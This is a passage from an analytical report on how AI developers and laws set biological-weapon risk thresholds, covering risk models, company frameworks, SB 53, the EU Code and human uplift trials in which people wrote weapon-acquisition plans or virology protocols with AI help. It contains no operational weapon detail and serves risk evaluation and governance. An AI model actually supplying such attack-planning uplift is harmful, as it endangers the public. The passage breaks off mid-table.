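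Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, works forwards from a hypothetical trial result to the yearly risk that one person or a very small group starts an epidemic. Righetti divides the people who could afford an attempt into about 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others. For each group, he estimates how many could do the laboratory work, how many of those would get past the practical obstacles, and how many would want to try. He multiplies these estimates together, and then by the chance that an attack turns into an epidemic, to get a baseline risk of 0.15% a year, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 1.4%.

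He then supposes a trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work from 1% to 11%, and that AI also helps them write satisfactory attack plans. He assumes that the biologists' success rate doubles, that the third group also improves, and that people outside the biologists' group become twice as willing to try. The number of capable people then rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly risk rises sevenfold, to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave somewhat lower figures, in which the risk rises from 0.1% to 0.6%.

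The risk rises less than the number of capable people because the newly capable ones are mostly not biologists. In Righetti's estimates, a biologist is ten times as likely to make an attempt as a science graduate, and the central figures imply that biologists account for roughly three-quarters of the baseline risk. The result also depends on the assumption that people are more likely to make an attempt when they think it might work. Without it, the same figures give a rise of about fourfold instead of sevenfold. The assumption is plausible, but nobody has good evidence for it.

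So an uplift of 11 in a trial does not mean the risk is 11 times as high. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed at laboratory tasks, and the median estimate of outbreak risk only roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters, the median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% assuming models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Both increases are at least four times the tolerance of 0.1 percentage points used above, so people who share the forecasters' views would need either a much higher tolerance or strong safeguards.

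### How steps compound

Most attacks take several steps, and an attacker has to complete all of them. Suppose an attack has five steps, and a person has a 40% chance of completing each one, regardless of how the others went. That person completes all five about 1% of the time. If a model makes every step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance at each step rises to 56% and the chance of completing all five rises to about 5.5%, which is 5.4 times as high. Perfect help with only one step, raising its chance of success from 40% to 100%, would make the overall chance just 2.5 times as high.

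Small improvements spread over many steps are therefore dangerous, and also hard to detect. A model can double the overall chance by raising the chance at each of the five steps from only 40% to 46%. A trial of one such step would need more than 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

By contrast, if nobody can complete one of the five steps, the overall chance is zero, however much AI helps with the other four. If one person in a thousand can complete it, the overall chance cannot exceed one in a thousand. Anterola and colleagues make this argument about biology, where language models help mostly with stages that depend on information, while physical work and hands-on skill limit people at other stages. They regard this protection as temporary because laboratory automation and specialised design software are already lowering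 those barriers.

The protection is also weaker when there is more than one way past the difficult step. If an attacker can try three independent routes, each with a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 49%. A risk model that includes only one route would put it at 20%. That is correct for an attacker who has the time or money for only one route, so the right figure depends on the attacker's resources.

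The five-step calculation assumed that success at one step is unrelated to success at the next. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume this independence and rarely justify it. The assumption is usually false, because people differ in skill. Suppose half of the attackers pass each step 70% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The average at each step is still 40%, but 8.4% of the attackers complete all five steps, not 1%, because nearly all the successes come from the skilled half. If everyone then gets a model that raises the unskilled half to 70% at each step, overall success rises to 16.8%, so the true uplift is 2. Multiplying the averages would instead give a rise from 1% to 16.8%, an uplift of 16. In this example, assuming independence understates the risk without AI by a factor of about eight and overstates the model's uplift by the same factor.

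The multiplication is exact if the figure for each step is the success rate among people who have passed all the earlier ones. Anterola and colleagues define their steps this way for biology and treat each class of attacker separately. This works in principle, but the figures will be hard to get from trials because few participants may reach the later steps. Other links between quantities are harder to handle. Jackson and colleagues note that a model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that might be related. Bayesian networks, which some of them have proposed for cyber risk, can represent such relationships, but experts still have to estimate how strong they are.

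For biology, Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet defend a numerical threshold. Cyberattacks are so frequent that a wrong estimate of their number, success or cost will eventually conflict with the data, but sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare to provide such a check. The researchers would prefer a threshold based on experts' estimates of the uplift at each step. It would be crossed if the overall chance of success at least doubled, say, in a tenth or more of the simulations, and the uplift came at the bottleneck steps. Estimates for those steps are still missing.

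### A step or a slope

A bottleneck can make one person's chance of success jump. Someone who can do every step but one gains nothing as the model's help with that step improves, until the help is good enough for them to succeed. Danger to society need not begin at a definite point, though, because people differ in skill and so need different levels of help.

Suppose skill follows a bell curve and the pass mark is four standard deviations above average. Without AI, 32 people in a million pass. If a model raises everyone's skill by one standard deviation, 1,350 in a million do, which is 43 times as many. The table continues the calculation:

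| Gain from AI (standard deviations) | People per million who pass | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | |
| 1 | 1,350 | 43-fold |
| 2 | 22,750 | 17-fold |
| 3 | 158,700 | 7-fold |
| 4 | 500,000 | 3-fold |

The rise is very steep but has no jump, and the curve doesn't identify a danger level. The ratio is highest in the early rows and the number of additional people is highest in the last one, so two people looking at the same table could reasonably set the danger level at different points.

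The figure of 43 depends heavily on the shape of the curve far from the average, where there are too few people to measure. A logistic distribution looks much like the bell curve near the middle but has more people at the extremes. With it, the same gain raises the number who pass only about sixfold. The conclusion that there is a slope is therefore much safer than any estimate of its steepness.

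A jump is possible if nearly everyone is stuck at the same step and AI removes that obstacle for all of them at once. An automated service that carried out the difficult step for anyone who asked would do this, because the customers' skill would no longer matter. Greater willingness could also make the slope steeper. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the science graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000. The model has no jumps, but this is weak evidence that the world has none, because a model that multiplies smooth quantities could hardly produce one.

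The forecasts collected by Parry and colleagues also slope upwards. The median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of novices succeeded in a future trial, 0.7% if 25% of those with AI did, and 1.3% if half did. This evidence is also limited, because a median can hide jumps that individual forecasters expected at different success rates.

Anterola and colleagues still prefer a yes-or-no trigger for cyberattacks. Stronger safeguards would apply once a model could complete an entire simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. They argue that this is harder to dispute than a particular success rate such as 5%, which someone would have to defend. This is an advantage, but success in the simulation rises with the amount of computing power the model may use, so a model that fails every time on one budget may succeed on a larger one. The rule therefore has to fix the budget, which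 makes the trigger a chosen point on a continuous scale, as a particular success rate would be.

A capability threshold is like a speed limit. Driving becomes more dangerous gradually as speed increases, and a limit is useful even though nothing special happens at exactly that speed. Similarly, a model just below a capability threshold is nearly as dangerous as one just above it. The right threshold also changes with the number of attackers, the strength of defences and the benefits at stake, and Google DeepMind accordingly expects to revise its thresholds as society adapts to more capable systems (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025). Because risk rises gradually, two thresholds may work better than one. In the UK nuclear industry, operators whose risk falls between the unacceptable and broadly acceptable levels must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further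 is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Even if risk rises smoothly with performance, it can jump over time because companies release models in separate versions. If the next version raises performance by one standard deviation, the number of capable people in the example goes from 32 to 1,350 per million as soon as they start using it. A company that waits until a model reaches the line may already be far past it. To avoid this, the company has to set its warning level below the line by at least the gain it expects from one version to the next.

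## The thresholds that companies and laws have written down

Twelve AI developers had published safety policies when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the strongest models, define their biological and chemical thresholds in words, with almost no numbers. To apply these thresholds, testers have to know who gets the help, what that person is trying to do, which tools are allowed when comparing performance with and without AI, and how much help meets the threshold.

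### What the three companies' thresholds cover

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers known weapons. A model reaches it when it can "significantly help" individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

CB-2 covers novel weapons. Under the current wording, in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches CB-2 when it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. With the model, a well-resourced team could do everything from designing the agent to releasing it, without having to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists, as it otherwise would. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions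 of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes, the "small number" might be hundreds, and the weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two levels. A model reaches "High" when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" (help they could not have got otherwise) that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. It reaches "Critical" when it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can be connected to tools and equipment and make a regulated or novel biological threat with no human involved. OpenAI was still classifying new models by these levels in 2026.

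The main threshold in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is "CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) uplift level 1". A model reaches it when, in a set of reference scenarios, it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". In April 2026 Google added a lower level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. Models at that level go through a lighter version of the same process. UK nuclear regulators use a similar two-level system.

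| Threshold | Which person | To do what | Compared with | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Basic technical background | Make or obtain known weapons, and deploy them | No year in the definition | "Significantly help" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced team with recent PhDs | Design and deploy a novel weapon | The best AI models of 2023 | Replaces a world-leading specialist |
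| OpenAI, High | Basic relevant technical background | Create known threats | Tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" help that enables success |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Develop a novel threat, or make one automatically | No year in the definition | Enables the expert, or replaces people entirely |
| Google, uplift level 1 | Low to medium resources | Cause harm in the reference scenarios | No generative AI | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |

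A model could cross one of these thresholds but not another that looks similar. For example, a model that helped science graduates make a known weapon but not deploy it would cross OpenAI's High threshold but not CB-1.

The companies' thresholds also cover different people. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which would exclude the English and philosophy students who counted as novices for Zhang and colleagues. Such students might gain more from a model than a chemistry graduate would, because they start from a lower level, or less, because they don't understand its answers, so a trial with them could be misleading in either direction. Google classifies people by their resources instead of their training, so its threshold covers an expert virologist with few resources.

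That virologist fits neither of Anthropic's thresholds. CB-1 concerns people with a basic background, and CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams working on novel weapons, so a trained biologist working alone on a known weapon falls between them. Yet Righetti's central estimates attribute roughly three-quarters of the baseline risk to people with doctorates in laboratory biology. The gap may not matter much, because a model that helps a biologist will often help a science graduate too, and CB-1 safeguards apply to every user. It would matter if a model gave advice that only a biologist could use.

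The thresholds are vaguest about how much help a model must give. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, points out that the High threshold doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Righetti counts about 20 million people with science or engineering degrees who could afford an attempt, so the threshold could mean 2,000 newly capable people or 20 million.

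Taken by itself, Google's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" is ambiguous in another way. It could mean any increase in the chance of a severe attack, or only an increase large enough that the added expected harm is itself severe. Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people and a model raises its probability by 0.001 percentage points. The model then adds one expected death, which counts under the first reading but almost certainly not under the second.

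Crossing a threshold also places heavier demands on some companies than on others. At Critical, OpenAI has committed to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. At CB-2, Anthropic would extend the protections it already uses for CB-1, such as automatic filters on conversations, to more kinds of request. A company has a stronger incentive to read an ambiguous sentence in its own favour when the required response is more demanding.

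### How Anthropic reworded CB-2

CB-2 has changed more than any other threshold in the table. In March 2025 Anthropic introduced a threshold for models that could substantially uplift "moderately resourced state programs", according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026). By April 2026 the wording was much broader, covering models that could "significantly help threat actors", for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", to make and deploy weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

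Anthropic soon found a problem with this version. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that, on "a very literal reading", that model and many others already gave such teams significant help, because they made people more productive in general. A chatbot that summarises papers and fixes code helps almost any research team, including a malicious one. Anthropic had meant much greater help, comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert. It also reasoned that CB-2 would be meaningless if it amounted to the same thing as CB-1.

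On 26 May 2026 Anthropic replaced "significantly help" with the present wording about substituting for scarce expertise. In its report on Claude Opus 4.8, the company said that the change clarified what it had always intended, and that its earlier arguments for placing models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these reports, argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is strictly harder to cross and therefore weakens the policy. He also objects that it treats the lack of a top specialist as the only bottleneck that matters.

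Mowshowitz is right that a model must give far more help to meet the new wording. Anthropic's own scoring scale shows roughly how much more. For its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic had experts rate the model's uplift from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model gives specific, actionable information and saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 is like getting the rare insights of a world-leading expert. A 2 seems to qualify as "significant help", but only a 4 clearly matches the current CB-2.

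The new threshold is not "strictly harder" to cross, though, because two other parts of the definition became easier to satisfy. The weapon now has to be only comparable to COVID-19 or worse, where previously it had to be far beyond it. The team may also be well-resourced instead of moderately resourced, so the model has less to supply. A model that replaced the specialist needed for a weapon on the scale of COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one.

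The new wording leaves out speed. If a team already employs a world-leading specialist and a model cuts the team's work from four years to one, the model stays below CB-2 because it has replaced nobody. Anthropic acknowledges that it is uncertain how much its models could speed up the work of people who already have the expertise. The old wording covered such speedups, but it also covered trivial savings of time. Adding a minimum, such as halving the time needed, would have excluded only the trivial savings.

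If Anthropic's account is correct, the rewording did not change how it judged its models. But outsiders had only the published sentence to go by, and anyone who read it literally in April 2026 would have concluded that several models had crossed the threshold, when the company was in fact applying a much higher one.

### Base years and competitors

All three companies compare their models with a fixed point in the past, but each uses a different one. OpenAI's baseline for its High threshold is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Google's is a world without generative AI. Anthropic's tests for CB-1 and CB-2 measure uplift against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023, including GPT-4. Any help that GPT-4 could give therefore counts as uplift for OpenAI and Google but not for Anthropic.

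The choice of baseline year can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose that science graduates succeed at some harmful task 8% of the time with the tools of 2021, 12% with those of 2023 and 36% with a new model. The uplift ratio is 4.5 against the 2021 baseline and 3 against the 2023 one. If both companies had set their limit at 4, the model would exceed OpenAI's limit but not Anthropic's. For its most worrying threshold, Anthropic gives 2023 only as an example, so it could move to a later year without obviously breaking its policy.

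Whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on a base year, but what the company does next can depend on its competitors. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, since its own release would then probably add little risk. OpenAI says it may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, provided that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces it publicly, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

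Each company can make a reasonable argument of this kind while the total risk climbs. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 0.10%, and eight companies in turn release models that each add 0.05 percentage points. The first release raises the risk by half, which looks alarming. The eighth adds the same amount but raises the risk by only 11%, from 0.45% to 0.50%. By then the risk is five times what it was at the start.

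OpenAI's conditions offer some protection against this. Two companies that both followed them could not keep undercutting each other, because each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. But one careless developer could still lead all the others to weaken their safeguards to just above its own level. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent that, but it is the hardest to check.

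Anthropic used to commit to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advances. Its policy now has one list of measures the company plans to take regardless of competitors, and another of stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to follow alone. It has promised to delay highly capable models in some situations, such as when all competitors with similarly capable models have strong safeguards that Anthropic does not yet match.

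The argument about pausing is serious, but a limit on total risk has to come from someone responsible for that total. Anthropic accepts this and writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and which cases are good enough.

### Words in place of numbers

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from aviation and nuclear power. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, so much of the shortfall isn't due to gaps in scientific knowledge.

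Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The assessors found that thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without any measurable condition, quantitative or qualitative. Companies also hedged important decisions, including whether to pause development, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". The assessors concluded that outsiders can hardly predict what a company will do, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

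These scores are for written policies, and a company with a vague policy may still behave carefully. The assessment dates from December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy and Google published its current version. But the CB-1 definition still depends on the word "significantly", and Google's new lower level applies when there is "material risk" of an attack.

Anthropic has tried more specific rules and abandoned some of them. Its first policy, from 2023, called for tests specified in advance and a sixfold safety buffer between the models it tested and the threshold. A year later the company replaced the fixed tests with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. It explained that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too strict, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each version. It dropped the sixfold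 buffer because nobody could predict with confidence how large the buffer should be. Google keeps a looser buffer by setting "alert thresholds", which should give warning if a model might reach the real threshold before the next full assessment.

Anthropic has good reasons to keep particular tests out of a policy that changes slowly, but they don't justify leaving out the level itself. A company could write that a model crosses CB-1 if it enables one science graduate in 20 to succeed within a year, and still change how it estimates that share. The company would choose that figure based on how much danger it will accept, regardless of the quality of its tests. Someone would have to defend the number, which is uncomfortable because plausible baselines vary widely. But a company that acts on the word "significantly" has already chosen a number or range of numbers without disclosing it.

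### What the laws require

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way a model can do this is by providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

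This definition doesn't specify a user, and it concerns the quality of the assistance rather than what anyone achieves with it. These can differ, as they did in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, where models that identified the right conditions on their own were little use to the public. A model could therefore meet the legal definition based on tests without human participants. This is a defensible choice for a law meant to prevent disasters, because some users will be much better than average at getting help from a model.

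SB 53 also contains a baseline, which excludes information that people can find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The baseline has no fixed year, so it moves as the public literature grows, but not when a competitor releases a more helpful chatbot. In that respect it is stricter than the companies' provisions about their competitors.

The law sets a much lower severity threshold than the companies set for themselves. OpenAI's framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and CB-2 starts at the scale of COVID-19. Anthropic handles this difference with a separate framework for legal compliance, which covers incidents with more than 50 deaths.

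SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds and fines them up to $1 million for each violation of their frameworks. SaferAI's assessors note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Vague wording makes this worse, because a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a model "significantly" helped people when the company said it didn't. The law may also discourage precise thresholds, because publishing a number gives the state something to measure the company against.

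In Europe, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The risks that signatories must assess include "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for people who want to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and significantly increasing the damage they could do. The part about barriers fits novices best, but the part about damage would also cover a model that helped a skilled team do more harm, even if it replaced no specialist. This makes the Code broader than CB-1 or High alone.

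The Code requires signatories to define levels of risk in terms of model capabilities and to make those levels measurable. It lists human uplift studies among the methods they can use, but it sets no numerical limit on uplift and no base year. As written, these requirements go further than SB 53, although much depends on whether regulators accept a word like "significantly" as measurable.

### If-then thresholds for biological tools

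The thresholds above were designed mainly for general-purpose models. Researchers also use specialised AI tools, for instance to design proteins, and a threshold about science graduates chatting to a model is of little use for software that only a trained biologist can operate. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), by Berke, Haydon and colleagues at the research institute RAND, proposes "if-then" rules for such tools. Each rule links a specific hazardous capability to a policy response, so governments and developers already know what to do if a tool acquires that capability. The responses include preparations that policymakers can make before anyone builds the tool.

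The researchers mainly complain that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to particular advances in these tools, and that current governance cannot respond in near real time. Experts at workshops described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* also preferred concrete triggers. They strongly supported if-then thresholds and wanted to replace broad hypothetical scenarios with specific, measurable indicators.

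Company thresholds are also if-then rules, but the condition is usually about whether a person succeeds, which takes a long and expensive trial to test. A rule about what a tool can do is quicker to check because testers can run the software on problems with known answers. It also doesn't need to specify who the user is, which is reasonable for tools used almost entirely by specialists. But a tool can meet the technical condition without making an attack any easier, if some physical step still stops the specialists who use it.

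## Biology trials on screen: planning and problem-solving

Researchers cannot ethically have volunteers make a biological weapon, so in most biology trials people write plans or solve problems at a computer. Anthropic ran one of these trials before it released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. It is the clearest case of a company giving a number for how much human-plus-AI performance is too much.

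Anthropic hired outside participants, in groups of 8 to 10, and gave them up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed, but they got no advice on how to use it. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric that covered the key steps.

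According to Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift ratio (U) of 5 or more would create "significant additional risk", while 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. The trial is therefore both a *rule-out test*, meant to show that a model is below a threshold (U ≤ 2.8), and a *rule-in test*, meant to show that a model has crossed one (U ≥ 5), though a result between the two limits is inconclusive.

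The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Every participant made critical errors. Anthropic calculated uplift ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Both are below the limit of 2.8, but Anthropic considered Opus 4 too close to it to rule out the danger.

Earlier trials had found less benefit from using AI. RAND ran a similar experiment in 2023 and found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with LLMs and plans written with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) attributes this result to the weaker models of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues count OpenAI's early trial with GPT-4 among the many studies with too few participants. Such trials were still rare in mid-2025. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute,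 compares seven AI companies and lists a trial only for Anthropic.

### A limit that no model could reach

The upper limit in Anthropic's trial, a U of 5, was probably out of reach, because the control group scored 25% and U could not exceed 4 unless scores could go above 100%. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, ask whether a U of 5 would require a score of 125%, and note that Anthropic did not publish the range of possible scores. On an ordinary percentage scale, the trial could clear a model or leave the question open, but it could not show that a model had crossed the threshold. The lower limit, which corresponds to a score of 70%, was reachable, and the Opus 4 group fell seven points short of it.

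Anthropic also stated the upper limit as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without giving a formula. Ho and Berg suggest two readings. The first divides the gain by the assisted score, (HAI − H)/HAI. This equals 1 − 1/U, which is 0.8 when U is 5, so it would be the same limit. The second is the plain difference, HAI − H. A gain of 80 percentage points would have required a score of 105%, which is also impossible. Perhaps Anthropic expected a slightly weaker control group, but even if that group had scored 20%, both readings would have required an average of 100% to count as significant added risk.

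Setting the limit as a share of the possible improvement, (HAI − H)/(1 − H), would avoid this problem. The Opus 4 group gained 38 of the 75 points available above the control group's score, or 51%, and the Sonnet 4 group gained 23%. A limit of 80% would have meant a score of 85%, and it would have been possible to reach whatever the control group scored.

The lower limit has a different weakness. It depends heavily on a few people in the control group. If that group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the U for Opus 4 would have been 2.8. In a group of nine, one person scoring 23 points lower would have been enough. Anthropic gives a margin of ±13 points for both the control group and the Opus 4 group. If these figures are standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for U runs from about 1.7 to 3.6, and if they are standard errors or confidence intervals, it is wider. The trial is therefore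 decent evidence that Opus 4 helped people write better plans, but it can't show whether the model's U is above or below 2.8. With scores this variable, Anthropic would have needed more than 100 people per group for the interval to exclude 2.8.

The ratio also depends on the starting point of the rubric, which is not public. If ten of its 100 points were for something every participant got right, leaving them out would raise U from 2.5 to 3.5, well past the lower limit, even though the plans were the same.

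Perhaps the most serious problem is that the trial measured the quality of a document, while a limit that comes from a threat analysis presumably concerns how often attacks would succeed. A plan that scores 63% and contains a fatal error may be no more useful to an attacker than one that scores 25%. If only a plan without critical errors counts as a success, the success rate was zero in all three groups, and U is undefined. However, a real attacker would have more than two days and might find some of the errors, so a higher grade probably does mean some extra danger, though nobody knows how much.

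Anthropic acknowledges that text-based trials are "substantially weaker proxies" for real attacks, which also depend on practical skill, access to materials and persistence. It nevertheless adopted a similar limit for the text trial and describes this as conservative. That is correct if a model helps more on paper than in practice, because the trial would indicate danger too early. But a grade that starts at 25% can at most quadruple, whereas an attacker's chance of success could rise tenfold, from one in 1,000 to one in 100. If real success rates start that low, the same limit could be far too lenient.

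Ho and Berg make several of these criticisms but still think the danger was impossible to rule out. They also found that Anthropic had disclosed more than its competitors. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no clear danger level for any biology test, so there was no number to criticise.

### Novices with several models

In their February 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, wanted to fix weaknesses of earlier trials, including small groups and the use of a single model. They recruited 57 novices and let those in the LLM condition use several of the best models of 2025, compare the answers and ask for long research reports. The models kept their ordinary safeguards, unlike those in Anthropic's trial.

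The study used eight sets of biology tasks. Ten participants, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered six sets of written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between tasks with LLMs and tasks without. Another 47 participants, who had studied science or engineering and could program, typically did one long task each, either with LLMs or without. They had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

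The 4.16-fold gain in accuracy (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) seems to be an odds ratio. The paper describes the interval as one for an odds ratio, and adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which gives an uplift ratio nearer 3.4. That is still a large effect, but novices with LLMs got more than four-fifths of these hard questions wrong.

The average also conceals large differences between tasks:

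| Task | Score without LLMs | Score with LLMs | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (solving laboratory problems) | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| One of three biology coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

The figure U = 5 appears in Anthropic's trial and, as an example, in the framework by Vaccaro and colleagues. If it were the limit, the same models would count as dangerous on the first task and safe on the other three. The first task has the highest ratio mainly because people did so badly on it without help. The coding task has a much larger gain in percentage points.

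On the long virology task, the difference between the groups was small enough to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is because they had given both groups the published paper describing the method. Finding the right source may be much of what an LLM does for a novice, and here the researchers had already done it for everyone. If so, the result supports only the claim that LLMs add little for someone who already has the right document. This explanation is a guess, because no group did the task without the paper. The participants' instructions also mistakenly omitted a required part of the task.

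On two of the three task sets where novices with LLMs beat experts, the Virology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the lead was about five and ten points. Experts scored 22.2% and 31.0%. They could use the internet but not LLMs, and they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The extra time could easily account for leads of this size. It can't have been the main reason novices did better with LLMs, because the novices without LLMs also had the extra time and scored only 5.1% and 10.4%.

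The written results also come from only ten people. They answered many questions, usually with two people per question, so the average for these ten is fairly precise. But ten people paid by the hour cannot represent everyone without biological training, and they are an especially poor guide to the rare person determined to cause harm.

Being right more often helps an attacker only if they can tell which answers to act on. When novices were 100% confident in an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with LLMs and about 35% without. Confidence was thus slightly more informative among LLM users, but a plan that relied on several such answers would still usually contain a mistake. Work in a real laboratory might expose some of these mistakes, whereas participants in the study were never told the correct answers.

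Zhang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about safeguards from the finding that 89.6% of participants with LLMs gave no indication of difficulty in getting past them. This is weak evidence, because it comes from automated labelling of what participants wrote, and they may have had difficulties they didn't mention. The same labelling recorded refusals by LLMs for 22% of participants in the control condition, who weren't using LLMs.

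### When the model does better alone

On most of the task sets where Zhang and colleagues tested the models alone, the best model outscored novices using LLMs. In the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which asks about basic laboratory techniques, the best model got 49.2% alone and novices with LLMs got 25.3%, a synergy ratio (S) of 0.51. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%, a ratio of 0.70.

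With S this low, users could cross a threshold on joint performance just by leaving more to the model. Suppose a company sets its danger level at 32.5%, the experts' score on the molecular biology test. Novices with LLMs score below this level, so the models pass. But if the novices had copied the best model's answers, they would have scored 49.2%, and that model would have failed.

The participants' behaviour suggests this is a realistic possibility. About 83% of those with LLMs tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure what to do when models disagreed. Checking is normally good practice, but people who know less than the model may replace right answers with wrong ones. In this study, those who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and an attacker with no training in biology could also defer to them.

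One response is to assume that novices get everything a model can offer. Anthropic did this in another test of Opus 4, which had 33 questions about biological weapons. It treated the model's answers as those of an "uplifted novice" and set the limit at matching or beating experts on more than 80% of the questions. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17 of the 33, or 52%. This approach costs little to run and leans towards caution for written questions. But a human trial is supposed to measure how much novices get out of a model, and the medical trial by Bean and colleagues shows how wrong it can be to assume they get everything.

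People using LLMs can also outscore the models alone. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test, novices with LLMs scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1% and the average model 10.7%. The models answered from a single prompt, whereas participants could spend up to four hours, consult several models and search the web. A few participants also found the questions posted online, which may explain part of their lead. Even so, people who combine several models and other sources can plausibly beat any single model.

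The higher of the two scores is therefore still the safer one to compare with a threshold. However, the study's "best model" was identified only after grading, and a novice choosing between five models wouldn't know which one it was. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the average model scored 41.1% alone, almost exactly the same as novices with LLMs. A trial could measure how well novices do by copying in practice if it told one group to pick a model and submit its answers unless they find a definite mistake.

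### Trials with trained biologists

Anthropic's trials in 2026 used people with far more training. In its April trial of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or biodefence, to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task that scientists had already published. They had 16 hours of working time. The rubric contained 18 points at which a mistake would make the whole procedure fail.

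This trial replaced the earlier ratio with a limit on the number of critical failures. Anthropic would consider the result notable if protocols written with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, or 10% of the possible 18. The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3. Anthropic also had the model write five protocols as an agent, without a biologist, and these averaged 4.0.

| Who wrote the protocols | Number of protocols | Average critical failures |
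|---|---|---|
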